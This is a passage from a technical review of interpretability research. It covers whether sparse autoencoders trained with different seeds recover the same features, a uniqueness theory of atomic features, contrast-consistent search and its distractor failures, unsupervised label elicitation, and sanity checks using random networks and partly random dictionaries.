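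On Pythia, the multistep encoder again has the lowest error, but now also the lowest overlap. Its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active latents, compared with 23 for plain TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. The search algorithm doesn't help here either, and reduces AbsTopK's overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. On DINOv2, an image model, the multistep encoder also has the lowest error and the lowest overlap.

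Nelson and colleagues think optimization is the main remaining obstacle on real activations, though they also consider that 4,096 latents may be too few. Another possibility is that the activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case many different dictionaries might fit them about equally well. A more capable encoder could then reduce the error without making the runs agree. These experiments can't distinguish this possibility from a failure of optimization.

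## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features again?

If a network has a fixed set of features and sparse autoencoders find them, a second training run with a different random seed should find the same ones. Reported agreement between runs ranges from about 20% to more than 90%. This range comes partly from real differences between autoencoders and partly from how researchers count matching features.

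### How to compare two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so the first task is to pair them across the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of atoms with the highest total cosine similarity. A simpler method pairs each atom with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, so several atoms can share a partner. If one dictionary contains five near-copies of an atom and the other contains only one, the nearest-neighbor method counts all five as matched and the Hungarian algorithm counts one. In practice the choice makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found nearly the same share of matched latents with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods' sets of matched latents overlapped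 by 98%.

How one summarizes the pairs matters much more. Suppose five pairs of atoms have cosines of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.30. Their average is 0.75. The share of matches is 80% at a threshold of 0.7, which most studies use, but 40% at 0.9. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses 0.9 and reports an overlap of only 0.198 between runs with 16,384 latents.

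One can also compare encoders. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder weights and the atoms separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar strict criterion along with the average cosine and the share of atoms whose cosine is above 0.7.

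Any of these scores needs a baseline, because random dictionaries also agree to some extent. The largest cosine between a random direction and m random atoms in d dimensions is typically a little below √(2 log m / d). For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions that is about 0.15, so chance practically never produces a cosine of 0.7. Chance matters far more in small simulations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions. After matching, the atoms of a TopK autoencoder had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Random atoms would score about 0.6 here, so the standard autoencoder barely beat chance. In another test, with 800 features and 80 latents in 20 dimensions, the score was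 0.74, compared with about 0.66 by chance.

Two latents can also point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether latents matched across runs are interchangeable, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output. The second change nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and number of latents. This never happened when Li shuffled the matches or when the second autoencoder's atoms had stayed at their random starting directions.

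A formula of Li's shows why similar directions are not enough. At the edited layer, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ the cosine between the latents' activations across all inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Li counts two contributions as nearly equal if this error is at most 0.25. If c is 0.7, the error cannot fall below 0.51, even if the two latents are always active together. The usual threshold therefore accepts pairs that are far from interchangeable.

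### The case for instability

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. On a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, two runs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them under the strict criterion. On Llama 3 8B, runs with 131,072 latents shared only 30%. The pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with close matches and one with little similarity, so most of the unshared latents were not just slightly rotated copies of latents in the other run.

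Training more runs adds matches only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had convincing descriptions, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in another run had a vague description and a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it. A single run can evidently miss features that another run finds.

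In their experiments, agreement fell as they increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, standard autoencoders and gated ones (which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) agreed more than TopK autoencoders did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss's many local optima, and suggest that TopK may worsen the problem because it switches latents on and off abruptly.

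Agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the features are canonical, however. Leask and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the latents are not "canonical units of analysis", even though they found more than 90% of latents shared between runs on GPT-2, using smaller autoencoders with an L1 penalty. They object that the features change when the dictionary grows, and that a second autoencoder trained on the atoms of the first can break them down into more specific parts. A canonical set of features would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and two runs of the same size can agree on a set that doesn't meet the last two conditions.

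### Which features recur

To study individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the initial weights. They called a latent "stable" if at least 95% of the other runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and "unstable" if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs.

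The stable latents carried most of the information that the autoencoder needs to rebuild the activations and that GPT-2 needs to predict the next word. Unstable latents were active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so a fair comparison has to remove more of them. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which makes the unstable group active about 1.6 times as often as the stable group. Removing the unstable group still did much less damage than removing the stable one. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader topics.

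They then asked whether different runs place their unstable atoms in the same part of the activation space. The directions that best summarized one run's unstable atoms described those of other runs almost as well, so the runs might be dividing up the same region differently. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, or roughly 460 of 768 dimensions, so this is weaker evidence than if all the unstable atoms lay in a few planes.

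Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how the effect can arise. They placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The features in the plane give the dictionary a spark of only 3, which is too low for the uniqueness theorems to apply. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real network has the same cause.

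Song and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. With 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the matched atoms of their best TopK autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, the average was 0.79. They had chosen each design's settings to maximize agreement, so these figures show what is achievable rather than typical. Agreement was higher for latents that were active more often. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

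Two runs can agree poorly even when the features they find are close to the true ones. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, with 160 latents for 80 true features, the best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the truth, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Several latents represented each feature about equally well, and the runs had different surplus latents.

### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

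In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK autoencoders on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error settled by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the average cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbor in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73. Stopping training when the error settled would have produced much less agreement between runs.

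Liu also divides each score by the score for random dictionaries. The 0.73 is 2.44 times the random score, so the random score must be about 0.30. Even identical dictionaries would therefore have a ratio of only 3.3 on the small transformer. On Pythia-410M the ratio reached 4.3 to 4.7, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5. The higher ratio doesn't mean better agreement, because random atoms have much smaller cosines in 1,024 dimensions than in 128.

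Early scores can also overstate final agreement. When Liu resampled dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without resampling. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme gap between reconstruction and agreement. The reconstruction error appeared to have converged while the similarity between atoms from different runs was still within 1.5% of the random score. Longer training made the atoms from different runs more similar, but agreement on when latents are active lagged behind.

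More training doesn't remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%. Runs that start with identical weights can also learn different features if they see the data in different orders. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the overlap between two such runs fell to 0.300 at the 0.9 threshold.

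### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a different explanation for changing dictionaries. They suppose that a network really does have a fixed set of features, and ask what an autoencoder too small to hold them all would learn. They write the network's representation of an input x as

f(x) = Az(x),

where A contains M atoms and z(x) has at most K positive entries and no negative ones. They assume half of the restricted isometry condition, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. They also assume that every combination of K atoms occurs, with coefficients that vary in all directions.

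Now suppose that another dictionary, with m atoms and at most k active at a time, also represents every input exactly and satisfies the same kind of isometry condition. Their uniqueness theorem has three parts:

1. k cannot be smaller than K.
2. If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same up to the order of their atoms.
3. If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem covered only the case of equal size and sparsity. The third part is new and gives the increase in active atoms that a smaller dictionary requires. For example, take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, with one active at a time. We can drop the third atom and rebuild it from the other two, but inputs that used it then need two active atoms instead of one.

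The proof of the third part links each true atom to the learned atoms that rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so it must be linked to at least as many learned atoms as it has members. Any group of up to K true atoms occurs together in some inputs, so it is linked to at most k learned atoms. Peng and colleagues show that if k is less than 2K, every group of true atoms, however large, is linked to at least as many learned atoms as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each true atom can then be paired with a different learned atom, so m cannot be smaller than M.

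The proof extends the claim to large groups by considering a smallest group that violates it, which must have more than 2K members. It connects the members in a tree, where each branch stands for a different learned atom shared by the two members it joins. A piece of this tree with 2K branches has 2K + 1 members. If we color these members black and white so that each branch joins a black member to a white one, one color has at most K members, and every branch touches one of them. These members would then be linked to 2K learned atoms, more than k allows.

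The theorem requires an exact representation and doesn't rule out a different dictionary that is larger than the true one and no sparser. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked them in Lean.

### The recovery principle

Real autoencoders are probably much smaller than the true dictionary and make errors. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. Let

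T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

be the total for all atoms beyond the m-th. If a dictionary of size m has an error within a constant factor of the smallest possible, it contains a close copy of every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. The copy is also active on nearly the same inputs.

The reason is that a dictionary of size m could keep the m most common atoms, with error at most of order T(m). A nearly optimal dictionary must therefore do well on most inputs that contain a much more common atom. For most combinations of K atoms that include this one, K learned atoms must span almost the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces leaves a single learned atom that points in nearly the right direction.

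The theorem assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that the autoencoder uses the same K, and that no atom always accompanies another. Its guarantee also covers very few atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is of order 1/m, and the guarantee covers only about the first √m atoms. For a dictionary of 4,096, that is 64 atoms, and the constant makes the number smaller. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, T(m) hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the guarantee covers a handful of atoms at best. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger fraction.

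A third theorem allows for nested features, such as "Python" within "code". For families of one broad feature and two narrow ones, it shows that a large enough dictionary has a separate latent for each feature in the common families. The result differs from Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary has no nested latents because Dorrell's argument relies on the L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues instead fix the number of active latents and leave room for both features. They also assume that the narrow feature's coefficient sometimes exceeds the broad one's, in which case full absorption would require a negative coefficient.

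On this account, features split because the dictionary is too small or too sparse. Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for "code", "Python" and "Java". Its best atom is close to "code", and the latent is active on all code. With two latents, the best atoms are "code plus Python" and "code plus Java", and no latent is active on all code. With three, the autoencoder can have one latent for the broad feature and one for each of the two narrow ones.

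### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors.

The first prediction is that many atoms of a small dictionary also appear in every larger one. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, 60% and 66% of latents recurred. Common features recurred more often than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

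The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data sets share the atoms that are common in both sets. Peng and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on five mixtures of data, some with no source data set in common. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because two components with nearly equal variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. Cluster centers from k-means would have been a harder test, since similar collections of text probably contain similar clusters.

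The third prediction is that large dictionaries will recover broad and narrow features together. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that identify words by their first letter or first two letters, cities by continent or country, and species by biological classification. Average accuracy was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. On Gemini, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab" at size 512. That share fell to 24% at size 2,048 and returned to 95% at size 131,072.

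This dip and recovery vanished when the small autoencoders could use 128 active latents, as the largest ones did. Splitting may therefore be due more to a shortage of active latents than of atoms.

About 2,900 atoms in dictionaries of size 4,096 recurred at every larger size, whereas the recovery principle guarantees at most 64 under the 1/i² assumption. So the theory predicted the direction of the results but doesn't explain why the agreement was so strong. It is also unclear whether the results extend to the layers inside a language model, where most safety researchers use autoencoders. Peng and colleagues describe testing this as a natural next step.

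They also compared the two embedding models, using activations because the models' directions aren't comparable. At size 131,072, about 11,000 latents (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.5. Shared latents included one for trade tariffs and one for comments in source code.

### Which disagreements are real

Peng et al. and Paulo & Belrose draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar measurements. The table shows how many latents recur when only the seed changes.

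| Network | Latents | Criterion | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | atoms | 92% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | atoms | 87% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | atoms | 75% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | atoms | 54% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | atoms and encoder weights | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,072 | atoms and encoder weights | 30% |

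All rows use a threshold of 0.7. The rows differ in more than size, but Paulo and Belrose found the same decline when they varied only the number of latents. They describe it as divergence with increasing scale, but the number of shared latents rises even as the proportion falls. The Gemini autoencoders shared 470 latents at size 512, 3,564 at size 4,096 and 17,856 at size 32,768. Both trends would occur if larger autoencoders reliably found more of the common features but also learned rare ones that they found less reliably.

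The contrast between 30% and Song and colleagues' 0.82 is also smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of latents and the second is an average cosine similarity. Song and colleagues also used fewer latents than either of Paulo and Belrose's main experiments, and they picked the most consistent settings, with only 20 active latents on Pythia-160M. Sparser TopK autoencoders agreed more in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments too, where the stable share was 62% with 32 active latents and 50% with 80. Short training can't explain Paulo and Belrose's low figures, because they used 8 billion tokens on Pythia-160M, sixteen times as many as Song and colleagues.

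Studies still disagree about which design is more consistent. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues rank TopK first and the standard L1 autoencoder last, with an average cosine of 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2, where 76% to 81% of the L1 autoencoder's latents were stable, compared with 50% to 62% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more consistent.

Dead latents may explain much of this. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoders were rarely or never active, and such latents stay close to their random starting directions. If the live half of the latents match at 0.8 and the dead half at 0.15, the average is 0.475. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with the same network, the same treatment of dead latents and the same measure.

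Worse reconstruction also doesn't fully explain L1's higher stability on GPT-2. In an L1 autoencoder that explained 85.6% of the variance, 76% of the latents were stable, compared with 62% in a TopK autoencoder that explained 86.2%. To reach that level of reconstruction, the L1 autoencoder needed 91 active latents and the TopK autoencoder only 32.

Leask and colleagues' objection is the hardest to answer with better measurements. About 30% of the atoms at size 4,096 fail to recur at every larger size, but only 13% fail to recur when the seed changes, so size seems to have its own effect. Peng and colleagues expect mixed atoms to separate as dictionaries grow, but the tests use the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true features, and nobody knows what a larger one would contain.

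### Designs that make runs agree

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, build their atoms from representative points of the data. Their dictionaries agreed much better across runs than those of ordinary autoencoders. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to how the two were compared. The archetypal runs all started from the same cluster centers and differed only in the order of the data, whereas the ordinary autoencoders started from different random weights.

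The cosine can also be misleading when the data are not centered. If all activations lie near (5, 0), the atoms (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92. Once we subtract the average, they point in opposite directions.

You can always get perfect agreement by using the same seed twice, so agreement is evidence about the network only if the runs could have produced different features. Methods that train two autoencoders together and reward them for matching have a similar problem. They may find better features, but the agreement no longer tests whether the data determine those features.

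Ordered autoencoders require the first few latents to reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, then a larger group that includes those latents, and so on. Besides fixing the labels, this can distinguish between two dictionaries that fit equally well as a whole, because their first parts may not fit equally well. Wang, Quach and colleagues' ordered version came closer to the true atoms in the simulation described earlier.

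Results for related designs are mixed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, training one TopK dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once raised the stable share from 52% to 72%, while explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. But in Song and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary, scored 0.63, and BatchTopK scored 0.77.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the atoms of several runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the further training made some of the atoms less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

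## Features that are reproducible but not meaningful

Song and colleagues point out that if every run finds different features, researchers have to interpret them again each time and can't check a published claim about a latent by retraining. In their small simulation, agreement between runs also followed the same curve over training as the recovery of the true features. But the simulated data were sparse sums of fixed atoms, and the autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were atoms. When these conditions aren't guaranteed, two runs may agree because they make the same mistake. For instance, k-means split the undivided bird population at the midpoint every time.

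### A probe for truth

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. A language model may repeat a common misconception even though its activations encode the right answer, so researchers want a probe for truth, preferably one that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

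CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability p of being true, by applying a linear function to the activations and squashing the result to between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

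[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one. The second term penalizes low confidence, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy the first. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

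Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h(q) be any such feature, for example 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the other term is 0 as well, and the loss is as low as it can be. For 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign the answers, and each has a perfect probe. (A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can only come arbitrarily close.)

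Their other theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of target answers, we can find the questions where the two disagree and replace each of the probe's two probabilities with one minus its value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the probe's answer to the question but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original loss favors pairs that add up to less than one. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected loss without this bias, which the replacement leaves unchanged.

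For a mixture of two bird subspecies, the only ambiguity was which group to call "first", but here we can swap true and false separately for every question. Even with a perfect truth probe, we wouldn't know which output means "true". In the experiments, researchers settle this by checking the probe's accuracy against known answers.

The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all of these features. A probe can represent almost any set of answers if the number of questions is less than half the number of activation dimensions, but not if there are many more questions. The feature that training finds then depends on the network, the prompt and the optimizer. Truth could still be the easiest feature to find, but the loss gives no reason to expect it.

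### Planted distractors

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to the prompts. In one experiment, they had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". They trained CCS probes with 50 random seeds and compared them with two simpler methods, k-means and the top principal component of the difference between the two activations.

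All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to chance (50%). The simpler methods now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. The CCS probes had varied a lot between seeds in the banana experiment, but here they consistently predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Someone who judged the probes by their agreement between seeds would have trusted them more in this experiment, although they were still wrong about the reviews.

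A third prompt showed that Alice classifies topics correctly except for texts about companies, where she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right ones, so a distractor doesn't always determine what a method finds.

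Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers. It is less clear what the unsupervised probes detected. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the apparent probe for Alice's opinion might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one Alice used. They also found that CCS and the top principal component make similar predictions, even though the principal component ignores consistency. The unsupervised results probably depend mostly on the pairs of texts, not on the special properties of truth.

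Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. To predict internet text, a model needs to represent what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A redundancy condition like the one for natural latents would rule out "Banana", which only one part of the text reveals, but not an opinion that a character repeats throughout.

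### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely on what the pretrained model already understands. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels y₁, …, y_N for the examples x₁, …, x_N with a high value of

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions).

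P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label, given the other examples and their labels. The sum is high if the labels follow a single rule that the model can learn from examples.

By itself, this sum has a degenerate solution in which every example gets the same label, because a model shown only examples labeled "true" will confidently predict "true" for the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore count contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both labeled true. Taken literally, this rule blocks "all true" but not "all false", so the model's own predictions have to steer the search away from "all false". The rule also breaks the symmetry between true and false that is a problem for CCS. If a problem has two different wrong answers, swapping the labels everywhere would label both of them true.

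The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions and recomputes U. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), and it lowers the temperature T over time. For example, it accepts a drop of 2 with probability 0.37 at T = 2 but only 0.02 at T = 0.5. Accepting some drops helps the search leave poor solutions early on.

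Repairing contradictions before judging a change also helps, because otherwise one correct label could never replace several wrong ones that agree with each other. The starting point still matters. When Wen and colleagues began with random labels for all the examples, the search often got stuck.

Models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging arithmetic solutions and the truth of common claims. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

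They then designed a task to make the method fail. The method had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant the one that mentions the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results theoretically. Coherent labels are those that can be described briefly using the pretrained model, and searching for them works when the model's prior is close to the process that generates the correct labels.

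The poem test shows that the method can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. It doesn't show what happens when the model associates the task more strongly with some other concept, as with Alice's opinion. When the model predicts that people will get a question wrong, the labels they would give might be just as easy to predict from each other as the true ones.

### Autoencoders on random networks

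Sparse autoencoders can also pick up structure that has little to do with what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For most of the random copies, they drew weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every word, so no word had a consistent representation.

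A language model described when each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder is active. It was then scored on how well it could use each description to tell which words in other examples activate the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores were about the same for trained and random weights, and close to chance for the control. Trained weights had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

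A short calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose the word vectors entering a layer are already sparse sums of atoms, x = Dz + n, where n is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wn,

which is a sparse sum with the same code z and a different dictionary, WD. An autoencoder can recover this structure although the layer has learned nothing, and two runs could agree closely about it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

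Defenders of sparse autoencoders accept the result but blame the scoring. One commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* notes that many latents in random networks are active on a single word, which makes them the easiest kind to describe. The commenter also cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a random one-layer model, which had many single-word latents too. Anthropic's researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest.

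Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

Another way to compare trained and random models is to measure how their latents affect each other. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each latent at the input of a network component influences each latent at its output. Far fewer of these influences were strong in trained models than in random ones. The gap appeared even with ordinary autoencoders, and it widened when the autoencoders were also trained to make these influences sparse.

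### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In the first baseline, the atoms stay fixed at their random starting directions. In the second, which is softer, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder's weights are frozen, so training adjusts only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents become active.

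The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The probing test predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still thinks that Parisians speak French. Its score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. The results for BatchTopK autoencoders, averaged over three seeds, were:

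| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft version scored 0.88 on automated descriptions of latents, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

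Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but in their own tests across all layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it changes no facts and preserves all of them. The frozen atoms achieve very little by that standard. On layer 19, every autoencoder, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the editing scores there hardly distinguish them from one another or from an edit that does nothing.

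The soft version is the only one that competes on editing, and it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction r can have the form

0.8r + 0.6u,

where training is free to choose the direction u at right angles to r. If u lies along a true feature, the atom's cosine with that feature is about 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active, and the description and probing tests depend on nothing else.

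The baselines still show that good scores on these tests don't require atoms that closely match features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection that includes the probing and editing tests. Two of its other tests turned out to be unfit for use, and the rest were noisier and worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones than researchers had assumed. A small gap between a trained autoencoder and a baseline may therefore reflect a weak test.

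### Tests with a known answer

To measure recovery directly, Korznikov and colleagues simulated data with known features, using 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned feature was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

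This simulation is a hard case because s log(K/s) is about 100, which puts it near the limit for sparse recovery. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data did determine the features when they were equally common. Like the simulations by Tang and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues, this one also doesn't show whether real activations have such features.

In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built the known answer into a working language model. They trained a small transformer with five layers on children's stories. Each of its feedforward layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active at each word:

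y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

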